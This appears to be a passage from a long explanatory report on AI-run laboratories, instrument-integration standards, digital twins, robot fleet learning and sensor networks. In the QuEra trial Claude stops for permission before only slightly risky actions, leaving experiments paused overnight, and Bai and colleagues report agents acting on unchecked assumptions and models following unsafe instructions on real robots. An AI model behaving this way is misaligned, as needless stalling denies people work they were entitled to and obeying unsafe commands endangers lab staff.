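| Task | GPT-5 with Ginkgo | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People chose the protein and the aim of lowering its cost | People typed each request |
| Defining the search space | People set the limits and bought ingredients, some at GPT-5's request | Agents chose what to vary, using the reagents and instruments that people had supplied |
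| Choosing the experiment | GPT-5, which received a rival preprint from people before round 4 | Agents |
| Carrying it out | Robots ran the plates, and people ran the tube tests | Robots, with human help after some failures |
| Interpreting and checking the result | GPT-5 analysed the data, and people guided and checked its final conclusions | Agents, with people interpreting some results |
| Upkeep and supply | People made the extract, DNA and stock solutions, loaded the machines and monitored them | People prepared and restocked reagents, cleared waste and serviced the machines |
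| Building the equipment | People built the laboratory and wrote its procedures and validation program | People built and configured the laboratory, and agents wrote the code for its instruments |

Language models made most of the choices in both projects and did much of the interpretation. AutoDNA's agents also took over the programming, which Smith and colleagues had kept from GPT-5 so that it would focus on the biology. People were still responsible for supplies and for building the equipment.

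The human share of the work looks small when measured by interventions during a run. A technician who loads a plate makes hundreds of measurements possible, and Smith and colleagues write that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of such a laboratory. Another common measure is unattended time. *AgentChemist* (2026) reports up to eight hours of titration and weighing without human intervention. AutoDNA's storage run was 25 times as long, but people restocked the system during the run, so the two figures measure different things.

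The human share of the work looks much larger if one counts everything the experiments needed. Smith and colleagues list what each of their 52 authors did. Twenty-seven made the DNA, extract, protein standards or stock solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, or ran experiments by hand, while only two ran GPT-5's design work and the related analysis. The list doesn't give hours, and some of the materials would be useful for other projects, so we can't tell from it exactly how much labour went into each task. But if people had stopped making extract, the search would have ended when the frozen supply ran out.

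Some of the remaining human work may be worth keeping. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist quoted by Turner, objects that nobody can keep track of what AutoDNA does once it is running. Zou points out that checking whether an experiment will run correctly is different from checking whether anyone should run it, and AutoDNA's simulation does only the first. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause an experiment. Those safeguards would require more human decisions than the published demonstrations did.

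## Can an AI system set up or extend its own laboratory?

AutoDNA's agents wrote code for more than 20 types of instrument, but people had installed and configured all the instruments. Most self-driving laboratories are less flexible than AutoDNA. A-Lab, for example, could not regrind a powder because its builders had not included that step.

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers equip and program a self-driving laboratory for particular procedures. If a new research question needs a procedure they did not foresee, specialists have to add the hardware and write the software. Even moving a machine to another part of the bench can make an existing procedure unreliable.

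### Connecting one more instrument

To add an instrument, engineers first have to make it accept commands from the rest of the system. *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the company noze, describes three machines at Carnegie Mellon University, each on its own computer. The robot arm took commands from files placed in a folder. The liquid handler, a pipetting robot, accepted only an older kind of Windows script. The plate reader had no interface for other programs, only buttons on a screen.

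The engineers must then adapt the experiment to the machine. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes how to move a procedure from a chemist's bench to a pipetting robot. Someone has to program the procedure in the manufacturer's software, measure where everything is, define the shape of each container, and find by trial how fast the robot should draw up each liquid. At the biotechnology company Genentech, the right speed was about 140 microlitres per second for water but 10 for a protein solution.

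### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, opened a trial of its Model Hardware Standard to selected laboratories and manufacturers. It had begun the project with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Anthropic claims that the standard cuts the time needed to integrate equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

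Each device gets a driver, software that translates between a computer and the device. All the drivers share a few simple commands. For example, "read" might get the temperature of an incubator, and "write" might set it. The driver also describes the device in a standard format, so that an AI agent can find it on the network.

These commands do not include facts such as a robot arm's weight or how fast it can safely move. Laboratories often keep such facts in paper manuals or rely on the machine's operator to remember them. With the new standard, users add them to the driver by describing them in ordinary language or answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The driver enforces these limits regardless of the language model's output. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests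 a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm as examples of such limits.

An agent can send commands one at a time or combine them into a script that runs without the model. Scripts help with long experiments and with operations too fast for a model to reason about at each step. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked through a camera how the beam had moved. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

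Other standards for connecting instruments already existed, such as SiLA 2, which dates from 2018. According to noze, the main difference is that the new standard includes a device description that a language model can read, with the device's physical constraints and safety limits. Anthropic plans to release the standard as open source but had not published the specification by 29 August 2026.

### The partner trials

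The results of the trials come from Anthropic and the partners that tried the standard, so none of them is independent.

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, reported the most thorough test. Its machines use lasers to control atoms, and each laser must stay at an exact frequency. A disturbance can push a laser to a wrong frequency and still leave it just as stable, so it appears to be working. An expert takes 5 to 10 minutes to restore the correct frequency.

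QuEra's engineers had written a recovery script that copied the expert's steps. According to noze, it succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra then gave the problem to four instances of Claude. One proposed a change, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser, and the fourth read the log. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. The resulting script reads the instruments, then adjusts only the controls that could correct the fault.

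QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the new script recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of fault. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier faults and 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. The laser also slipped 43 times by itself during the project, and the system recovered it every time.

The final script contains no AI, so the 99.3% measures the program that Claude wrote, not Claude's ability to operate a laser from moment to moment. QuEra ran the trials on a test system rather than a working quantum computer. Its staff set the scope, reviewed the work and decided what counted as proof, and a laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from pursuing ideas that only looked right. QuEra says the old script took two to three weeks to write, while noze says it took several months.

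In a second project, Claude tuned the 12 settings that keep the laser steady and cut the error it was targeting from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. Measurements with a separate instrument then showed no difference between Claude's settings and a specialist's new attempt across most of the frequency range. The specialist's settings left one source of noise near 220 kilohertz, which Claude's suppressed about a thousandfold.

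Carnegie Mellon used the standard for dose-response experiments, which measure how an effect changes with the amount of a substance. noze reports that writing the drivers and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours, compared with the several weeks a manufacturer usually needs. The experiments ran about three times faster than before.

In the first run, the highest dose was too strong for the plate reader to measure properly, and the results fitted the expected curve poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the highest dose and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate without human help. The researchers also deliberately introduced six faults, such as a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera. The system blocked all six before any machine moved, but six cases are too few to show how it would handle unplanned faults.

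### Foam and missing interfaces

At Genentech, Claude had to measure protein concentrations with a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Protein solutions foam easily, and bubbles disturb the pipetting and the reading. When bubbles caused an error, Claude treated it as a software bug and retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain the cause. Claude then moved to clean wells and mixed less for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of its reusable instructions.

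QuEra had a similar problem. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. It also stopped to ask permission before actions that were only slightly risky, so some experiments stayed paused all night.

A camera can help if the fault is visible. At Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding. The system searched the network for a suitable machine and suggested spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge.

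The standard does not work with equipment that lacks a programming interface. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic said that the company is working with manufacturers to add the necessary connections (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*). The Carnegie Mellon team's work suggests that some of this equipment can still be automated, since the team wrote a driver for a plate reader that had only on-screen controls. Software can operate on-screen buttons, but a machine with physical knobs would need new hardware or a robot to turn them.

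### Trying it first in a digital twin

An agent that experiments with unfamiliar equipment can break it. One precaution is a digital twin, a simulation that software keeps synchronized with a particular laboratory. The agent can try an action in the simulation before the robots carry it out.

Delley and colleagues built a digital twin of a pipetting system at Google. The twin tracks the position and contents of every container, and the software tests each new block of commands on a copy of the twin's current state. In one case, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the plan because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and took its samples in two groups of four.

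A twin can only predict effects that its builders have included. Delley and colleagues' simulation tracks volumes but did not model how dye settles, so it could not predict a problem that arose in another test. The agent diluted four dyes in steps that should each have halved the concentration, but for three of them the concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 per step. The agent suspected poor mixing, but a person had to watch the video to find the physical cause. The tips were at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, and some were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed how it mixed, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

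### Building a twin from photographs

In November 2026, Bai and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the University of Amsterdam described a "self-building laboratory" in which agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra construct the digital twin themselves and use it to learn new procedures. A user supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the room, details of the equipment and any existing software connections.

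The system builds the twin in stages:

1. It identifies each machine in the photographs and searches for an existing 3D model.
2. If it finds none, it builds an approximate model from manuals and pictures, including moving parts such as doors and drawers.
3. It arranges the models to match the photographs.
4. It moves a camera on the robot's wrist around the room, compares the real views with simulated ones, and corrects the positions.

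The simulated machines accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agent can send a command to either. A motion planner uses the twin to find collision-free paths for the robot. These paths often work for carrying objects in the real laboratory, but tasks that need millimetre precision still require practice on the real equipment.

### Learning to load a machine made for human hands

The hardest of these tasks was putting a plate of samples into a chromatography instrument, which separates a mixture into its components. The manufacturer had designed the instrument for people. A robot had to press the front of a drawer to release a spring lock, pull the drawer open, and lower the plate into a holder with less than 0.4 millimetres to spare on each side.

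The researchers attached a fixture with two magnets to the drawer, and the agent tried to pull the drawer open with matching magnets on the robot's gripper. The magnets separated before the drawer was fully open, and the force sensor recorded the drop in load. The agent then tried other movements in the twin and chose to hook one finger behind the front panel. The twin also showed that a fully open gripper would hit the panel, so the agent opened each finger by only one millimetre to release the plate.

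The robot eventually completed the whole sequence, from moving the plate to closing the drawer, in 32 actions. Bai and colleagues give no success rate over repeated attempts, so the procedure's reliability in daily use is unclear.

Working out each movement this way was too slow for chemistry, so once the agent had a working method, it wrote a script with fixed actions, sensor checks and recovery steps. The script runs without the language model unless something happens that it does not cover.

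*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested another way to reuse experience. Its system at Peking University stores notes instead of finished scripts. One note records that a solution starting at pH 7.74 probably needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. With such notes, a robot took 48.2% less time to bring a solution to a target pH.

### Printing a missing part

The Toronto and Amsterdam group also had a device that lights and stirs small vials, but one of its slots had no vial holder. The agent designed a plastic holder with three openings and a gap of 0.25 millimetres on each side, and made it on a desktop 3D printer.

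The twin predicted where the finished part would be on the printer. The wrist camera showed it about 12 millimetres away, so the agent corrected the robot's grip. The robot then lifted the holder, fitted it into the slot and pressed it down. A second arm handed over a vial, the first arm placed it in the holder, and the device stirred the liquid for a minute.

The holder is a real but modest extension of the laboratory. It has no moving parts or electronics, and the printer, robots and stirring device were already there.

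### What was real, and what did people do?

The physical demonstrations all began with equipment that people had bought and installed. Bai and colleagues list an empty room among the possible starting points, but they show the design of new rooms and layouts only in simulation.

| Demonstration | Where it took place | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Making light-emitting crystals | Real laboratory | Stock solutions, starting information and approval of the plan |
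| Loading the chromatography instrument | Real laboratory | Magnetic fixtures and measurements of the drawer |
| Running a flow-chemistry machine | Real laboratory | The assembled machine, extra cameras, and guidance on needle depth and filling the tubes |
| Printing and fitting the vial holder | Real laboratory | The printer, robots and stirring device |
| Arranging equipment in a sealed glovebox | Simulation | The task and a model of the glovebox |
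| Coordinating several workstations | Simulation | The goal and photographs |
| Moving samples through a building | Simulation | The building plan and instructions for equipping it |

The first experiment made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. The system planned 48 recipes with two copies of each, wrote 236 commands for the pipetting robot, and directed 19 stages of sealing and moving the plate. After eight hours at 60 °C, the brightest samples were among those with the most alkaline buffer. The experiment used ingredients from published work and ran for only one round, so it tested the laboratory rather than searching for a better material.

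In the flow-chemistry test, the researchers withheld the machine's existing control software but gave the agent the published description, drawings, photographs, videos and basic commands. The agent took about 90 minutes to build a twin and a model of the machine's 28 fluid channels. After calibration, the model predicted when liquid would arrive at each sensor. In 12 measurements not used for calibration, the liquid took 5 to 10 minutes to pass through, and the predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds.

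The agent then ran ten reactions. Seven were suitable for comparison, and their results differed only slightly. The group did not repeat the conditions in that comparison, so the data are weak evidence about which conditions work best, though better evidence that the agent could operate the machine.

The simulated demonstrations are more ambitious than those on real equipment. In one, the agent tested 10,000 combinations of equipment position and gripping angle for the glovebox. In another, two robot arms passed a rack of six vials between them, and a wheeled robot took the rack to a different workstation. On real equipment, two arms passed only a single vial. The largest simulation used a model of a Toronto building still under construction, in which a robot carried a sample along corridors and took a lift to another floor.

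People also supervised the physical work. Agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, or were so cautious that they stopped making progress. Some disagreed with one another until a person intervened. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system reduces total human work. They name that as the next step, along with testing whether the system improves from one task to the next.

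### What the agent cannot check

According to Bai and colleagues, what an agent can build depends on what it can "observe and verify" in the laboratory. Some of their machines failed without an error message, so the agent could not tell a failure from a success. It could not insert plates precisely until it had a force sensor, because the cameras did not show when a plate touched the holder. In the flow-chemistry machine, the cameras could not show how deep the needle should go, and a person had to help set the depth.

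This probably explains much of the difference between the trials at QuEra and Genentech. QuEra's system measured the laser's wavelength directly, so it could reject a wrong frequency that looked stable. Genentech's system reported a problem with the liquid, but Claude did not recognise that foam was the cause. More reasoning might have helped at Genentech, but it could not have replaced the missing force sensor in Toronto.

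Safety checks in a digital twin are also limited, because the twin can predict collisions only between objects it contains. Bai and colleagues warn that chemical hazards need separate checks. They also cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. Their laboratory therefore limits the robot's speed and stops it after unexpected contact, regardless of the language model's commands.

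Bai and colleagues see the strongest case for self-building laboratories in places engineers cannot easily reach, such as remote field stations, contaminated sites and space. It would also be harder for a person to measure a drawer, set a needle's depth or install a missing sensor there.

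## What do robots learn from data they collect themselves?

A robot arm in Toronto learned to open a laboratory instrument's drawer partly from failure, when its magnets came loose too early. Other robots now learn to fold clothes, pack boxes and make coffee from records of thousands of their own attempts. This practice can turn a robot that usually succeeds into one that nearly always does. In the largest recent projects, however, people first recorded many demonstrations, then judged the robots' attempts and reset the scene.

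### Why robots have no equivalent of web text

Robots have no archive of movement comparable to the text that language models learn from. A video of someone folding a shirt shows where the hands go but not how hard the fingers grip, and a robot with different joints would still have to work out which motor commands produce the same fold. A robot policy, the learned program that turns sensor readings into movements, needs examples that pair what a robot sensed with what its motors did, recorded many times a second. These records are also large. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that a single attempt at packing a phone into its box, about two minutes long, takes up 1.58 gigabytes.

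Robot developers have four main sources of data:

- In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while software records the sensor readings and the commands.
- With wearable or handheld devices, a person does the task directly while a camera, a sensor glove or a handheld gripper records the movement.
- In simulation, a virtual robot practises on virtual objects.
- In autonomous practice, a real robot tries the task by itself and software records what happens.

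| Source | Cost | Quality | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High, because every hour needs a robot and a trained operator | Fits the robot's own body and sensors, but is limited by the operator's speed and skill | Steer every movement |
| Wearable or handheld devices | Lower, because no robot is needed | Natural movements in real places, which software must adapt to the robot's body | Perform every movement |
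| Simulation | Low per attempt, once someone has built the simulation | Complete records, but cloth, liquids and contact only approximate reality | Build the virtual objects and tasks |
| The robot's own attempts | Robot time, wear and breakages | Contains the robot's real mistakes, but sometimes few successes | Score attempts, reset the scene, repair the robot |

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, acknowledges in its announcement *π\*0.6* (2025) that such models still learn mainly from demonstrations people collect by hand.

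### Half a million hours

The largest collections have grown quickly. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company's *GEN-1* reports half a million hours for the successor model, announced about five months later. Recording the extra 230,000 hours in that time would take more than 60 recorders running day and night.

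Generalist AI claims that data no longer limit robotics. The growth of its dataset supports the claim if it means that companies can now collect as much data as they want. But the company's results suggest that more data would still help, because its models' errors fell predictably as the dataset grew. Those errors measure how well a model predicts the next recorded action, which is easier to test than whether a robot completes a task such as folding clothes.

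The result that attracted the most attention for GEN-1, Generalist AI's robotics model, is the 99% success rate in the headline of Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Generalist AI cautions that GEN-1 cannot do every task and, according to The Robot Report, that some tasks need a rate above 99% to be useful. At 99%, a robot that packs 500 boxes a day would fail on about five of them. Humanoid Guide's *GEN-1.5* lists a newer version that learns a new task from a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds.

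### Practising in a bin

Learning from a robot's own attempts is a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy.
2. A person or a program scores the result.
3. Software changes the policy to make successful movements more likely.
4. Someone or something resets the scene, and the robot tries again with the new policy.

Researchers at Google chose a task in which checking the result and resetting the scene needed almost no human work. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues reported that between 6 and 14 robot arms had made more than 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over two months. After each attempt, software checked whether the gripper had closed on something and compared pictures of the bin before and after the arm dropped it. Dropping the object back into the bin also reset the scene. People mainly had to change the objects from time to time.

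A neural network trained on the data learned to predict whether a movement would end in a successful grasp. In 2018, Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google used 580,000 grasp attempts to train a policy that picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning while Deploying* that this line of work concentrated on short tasks. A robot that drops an object in a bin can try again, which it can't do after dropping a full teacup.

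Google DeepMind's AutoRT, published in 2024, moved data collection into ordinary offices. One model described the images from a robot's camera, a language model suggested tasks, and written rules filtered out unsafe or impossible ones. Over seven months, 52 robots made 77,000 attempts at more than 6,000 tasks, with up to 20 robots working at once. Each human supervisor watched three to five robots.

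AutoRT's robots acted without a remote operator in about 96% of attempts. Nearly all of these attempts used simple scripted movements, which succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with about four-fifths for remote operators. A high autonomous share is therefore a poor measure of how much useful data a fleet collects.

### Finding the mistake in a long task

Many robots learn only by imitating demonstrations. Physical Intelligence explains that a small mistake puts such a robot in a situation slightly unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make a larger mistake. The errors build up until the task fails. Imitating its own attempts would not help, because the robot would learn to repeat its mistakes.

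A score for the whole attempt is also too crude for a long task. In the company's example, a robot making espresso struggles to fit the portafilter, the handle that holds the coffee, into the machine. The mistake was made earlier, when the robot picked it up at the wrong angle. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method called Recap that tries to locate such mistakes:

1. The robot attempts the task, and each attempt receives a label for success or failure. An expert may take over by teleoperation to show how to recover from a mistake.
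2. The researchers train a value function, a model that estimates from the camera images how far the robot is from finishing.
3. Software uses changes in this estimate to mark each action as helpful or unhelpful.
4. The policy trains on all the actions with their marks attached. When the robot goes back to work, the software asks the policy for helpful actions only.

The mark depends on a quantity called the advantage:

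A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the robot observes at step t, V is the value function, r is the reward for each step, and n is the number of steps being evaluated. Suppose the reward is −1 for every step, so that V is minus the expected number of steps left. (The method rescales these numbers, but the idea is the same.) Before picking up the portafilter, the robot expects to need 400 more steps, and the grasp takes 50. If 350 steps remain afterwards, the advantage is −50 − 350 + 400 = 0, because the grasp went as expected. If a crooked grasp raises the remaining steps to 600, the advantage is −250. This negative advantage identifies the grasp as the mistake, even though the failure appears only later.

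The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Practice and corrections then more than doubled both its success rate at making espresso and the number of drinks it made per hour. The robot also assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory and folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to it. Amin and colleagues report that it made espresso continuously for 13 hours, while the company's announcement describes an 18-hour day, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m.

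The training used both the robot's own attempts and the experts' corrections, so these results do not show how much each contributed. A customer's account published by Physical Intelligence describes clear improvements in packing online orders with each of three generations of the model, but larger models and more demonstrations could also explain them. According to Live in the Future, a newer model, π0.7, learned from many types of robot, videos of people and autonomous episodes.

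### Ninety-six robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, reports the clearest test of robots practicing without further human corrections. Up to 96 two-armed robots shared one policy. For each of five tasks, people first gave demonstrations and then corrected the robots' mistakes. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure, reset the table and watched for danger.

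The software copied movements only from successful attempts, and it used the failures to choose which of those movements to train on most. For each failed attempt, it took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searched the successful attempts for the most similar moments, usually keeping the ten best matches. It then added a second of movement before and after each match and trained on these stretches more often. If robots often failed while lining up a plug, for example, the policy would train on more examples of plugs going in correctly.

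The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not contributed any training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
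| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

With 120 trials, a measured rate of 98.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 94% to 99.5%. The policy also beat six human teleoperators on all five tasks. The teleoperators succeeded 75.0% of the time in phone packing, but they were controlling a robot, which is far clumsier than using their own hands.

Human teaching still accounted for most of the improvement. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3% across the five tasks, human corrections raised it to 81.0%, and the robots' own practice raised it to 97.3%.

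Practice also made some policies worse. With eight robots, success in stool assembly and phone packing fell below the starting level. With 16 robots, success in phone packing rose from 79.2% to 86.7%, but it fell to 64.2% when the researchers switched off the search for similar moments. Collecting successful attempts is therefore not enough, because results also depend heavily on which ones the policy learns from. Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The comparison can't show whether a few robots working for longer would have done as well.

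It is also uncertain whether this method beats Recap in general. Phone packing dropped to 75.0% with the fleet group's version of Recap, but that version ran for only one round, while Recap allows several. The group was also comparing a rival's method with its own.

### Who scores the attempts and resets the scene?

One training run with 96 robots lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 and produced 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute excluding an hour's break. Someone had to judge each attempt and put the phone, charger and box back in place, so the robots stopped while the operators had lunch.

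A fault affected at least one robot every 22 minutes on average. The software restarted failed programs without stopping the rest of the fleet, so the robots lost only 1.3% of their time to faults. People still handled hardware repairs. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were working at any moment. Since faults caused so little of the lost time, most of the other 31 were probably waiting for an operator to judge an attempt or reset a table.

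A program could do some of the scoring. *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites work by Ghasemipour and colleagues, who trained a model to predict how many steps remained in a task. They used its predictions as a reward and to detect success, which let a group of robots practise with little human supervision. Such a program could misjudge success, as A-Lab's software could when it relied on X-ray analysis. If it counts a half-closed box as closed, the robot will learn to leave boxes half closed.

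Resetting is harder to automate because it is often a separate physical task. A robot that folds a T-shirt might also learn to unfold it, but it can't return tea leaves to their dry state or rejoin a sliced orange. Zhu and Cai list irreversible consequences among the main differences between physical and digital systems. Fleet training therefore depends on either tasks that leave the materials reusable or a supply of fresh materials and people to lay them out.

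### How much of the data did people produce?

Wang and colleagues trained one policy on 16 AgiBot robots to do eight tasks. Four involved stocking shops, and the other four were longer: brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes.

| Data | Hours | Who moved the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 336.6 | People |
| Deliberate exploration of failures | 187.9 | People |
| Attempts by earlier policies | 128.0 | The robot |
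| New attempts by the fleet | About 60 | The robot, with people taking over when needed |

People guided at least 74% of the roughly 710 hours. The new attempts made up less than a tenth of the data, but they influenced training more than their share would suggest because about half the examples in each training step came from them.

Imitating the demonstrations gave an average score of 0.76. Training on all the stored data, including the failures, raised this to 0.88, and adding the new attempts, which took the fleet four hours, raised it to 0.95. On the four long tasks, the corresponding scores were 0.68, 0.79 and 0.91. The paper calls 0.95 a success rate, but that is not quite right for the long tasks, because trained evaluators gave each step one point for success, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, and nothing for failure. A robot could therefore score well on making tea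 even if it spilled a little.

The method also needs a value function, and a fleet makes it harder to train. The same situation may lead to success on one robot and failure on another, and an average hides the rare attempts that went well. The value function therefore predicts a range of outcomes, and the software uses a figure from the upper part of that range. During deployment it sets the level, within fixed limits, by

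τ = 0.9 − 0.3H

where H is the uncertainty of the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is certain, the software uses the value that lies above 90% of the range. If H is 0.5, it uses the value above 75%, a less optimistic estimate. When Wang and colleagues used a single number instead of a range, the final score on the long tasks was 0.78 rather than 0.91.

The researchers acknowledge that the training does not explicitly take safety into account. This matters more when a robot practices on its own than when it learns by imitation, because a robot that learns by trying will sometimes try something harmful. AgiBot staff took part in both this work and the 96-robot project, so neither is an independent test of the company's robots.

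### Driverless cars

Cars are the largest fleet that collects data in public. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. But most driving is uneventful, and another hour on a clear motorway adds little to a policy that already handles motorways. It is harder to find the few useful seconds, such as when a mattress falls off a lorry.

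In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described one way the company collected data from its cars. People drove the cars, while onboard software could save a short clip when something looked unusual. Tesla's engineers wrote 221 triggers for saving clips, including one for when the camera and radar gave conflicting readings.

Software then labelled the position and speed of each vehicle in the clips, and people checked the results. Labelling after the event is easier than recognising objects on the road, because the software can use later frames. If a cloud of dust hides a car for two seconds, the frames before and after show where it must have been. Engineers trained a new network on the labelled clips and installed it in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it made predictions but did not control the car. Its mistakes produced more clips, which went through the same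 process. After seven rounds, the dataset held a million clips and six billion labelled objects.

Tesla's customers were driving anyway, so the company did not need to hire anyone to demonstrate driving or to reset the road. A household robot has no such source of free demonstrations. At Tesla, human engineers still decided what counted as unusual, so an event that matched none of the 221 triggers could go unrecorded.

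### Skill and scientific findings

Chen and colleagues distinguish between learning what to investigate, where to search and how to act. Robots that practise packing and folding learn how to act. Chen and colleagues' own laboratory did two of these kinds of learning at once when it searched more than 200 million possible conditions for removing a red dye from wastewater. In 15 rounds, Bayesian optimisation raised the share of light passing through the treated water from 82% to 99.7%, which corresponds to 98.5% less dye. Another laboratory could try the best conditions and report a different result.

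The laboratory's robot also learned to operate instruments whose positions varied. This skill is stored as numbers in a neural network. Another robot of the same type could probably use a copy, as the tests on new robots in the fleet project suggest, but a chemist could not learn about the instruments by reading those numbers.

A policy can also rely on a fact without that fact being recorded explicitly. Physical Intelligence's robot sometimes picks up several flattened boxes stuck together and puts the extra ones back. Its training data must contain information about how cardboard behaves, but training does not produce a measurement of how strongly the sheets stick or an explanation of why. Practice also changes many aspects of a robot's behavior at once, so a higher success rate at folding shirts does not by itself show whether the robot has learned to grip more gently or to move more slowly.

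The fleet projects' findings came from comparisons that people designed. The researchers ran the training with and without the search for similar moments, keeping everything else the same, to learn how much that search contributed to phone packing. The robots supplied the trials, as yeast cultures did for Adam, and the result was about how robots learn.

Driving logs are closer to ordinary research data, because the cameras record how other people behave. A traffic researcher could use them to study how often drivers give way at a crossing. But the clips that Tesla's triggers saved would be a poor sample for this, because the engineers chose them to correct the software's mistakes, not to represent normal traffic.

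## What do sensor networks supply, and who decides what they measure?

Most sensor networks measure things that nobody can rearrange for a test, such as oceans, stars and weather. Similarly, a researcher with driving logs can count how often drivers give way at a crossing, but can't move the crossing to see whether more would stop.

### What observation can and cannot show

For years, studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause than among women who did not, and many doctors concluded that the hormones protected the heart. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to hormones or a placebo. In 2002 it reported somewhat more heart disease among the women taking hormones. A likely reason for the earlier pattern is that women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier to begin with.

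This can happen in an example with invented numbers. Suppose that half of all women are rich and half are poor. Without hormones, 2% of rich women and 6% of poor women get heart disease, and hormones raise every woman's risk by a quarter. If 80% of rich women take hormones but only 20% of poor women do, 3.5% of users get heart disease, compared with 5.2% of the others. The hormones look protective although they harm everyone who takes them. If a coin toss decides who takes them, 5.0% of users and 4.0% of the others get heart disease, so the harm is visible.

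In symbols, with s for a woman's social position, the observer and the experimenter calculate different things:

P(ill | hormones) = Σₛ P(ill | hormones, s) P(s | hormones)

P(ill | do(hormones)) = Σₛ P(ill | hormones, s) P(s)

The "do" means that someone imposes the treatment. An observer who has recorded s can work out the second line without a trial, but not if the hidden difference is something nobody thought to measure. Sometimes a natural event imposes the treatment. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, and climate scientists could compare their predictions with the cooling that followed.

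### Floats, a telescope and weather stations

Argo is an international array of about 4,000 robotic floats that measure the temperature and salinity of the ocean. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's fact sheet *Argo* (2026) describes their ten-day routine. A float sinks to 1,000 metres, drifts for about nine days, descends to 2,000 metres and takes readings on the way up. At the surface it sends the readings by satellite, receives new instructions and starts again. The array therefore produces about 400 sets of readings a day. The United States supplies more than half of the floats. NOAA's *U.S. Argo Data Assembly Center (DAC) Monthly Metrics Report* (2026) gives a median delay of 3.3 hours before data from the US floats reach users.

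Floats drift with the currents, so some parts of the ocean have too many and others too few. Each lasts about six years. Argo says it needs 500 to 600 new floats a year, while WHOI's fact sheet gives the actual number of launches as more than 800 a year. People launch them from ships, and WHOI lists 32 floats for one 2026 voyage of the research vessel Roger Revelle.

Funding largely determines what the floats measure. A standard float does not record oxygen or acidity, and it descends only to 2,000 metres. Argo has designed floats for ocean chemistry and for the deep sea, but the chemistry fleet has reached only 40% of its planned size and the deep-sea fleet 20%, and long-term American funding for both is uncertain. In a statement published by EU4OceanObs (2025), Mathieu Belbeoch, who manages the centre that coordinates such instruments, described the observing system as fragile and budgets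 as shrinking.

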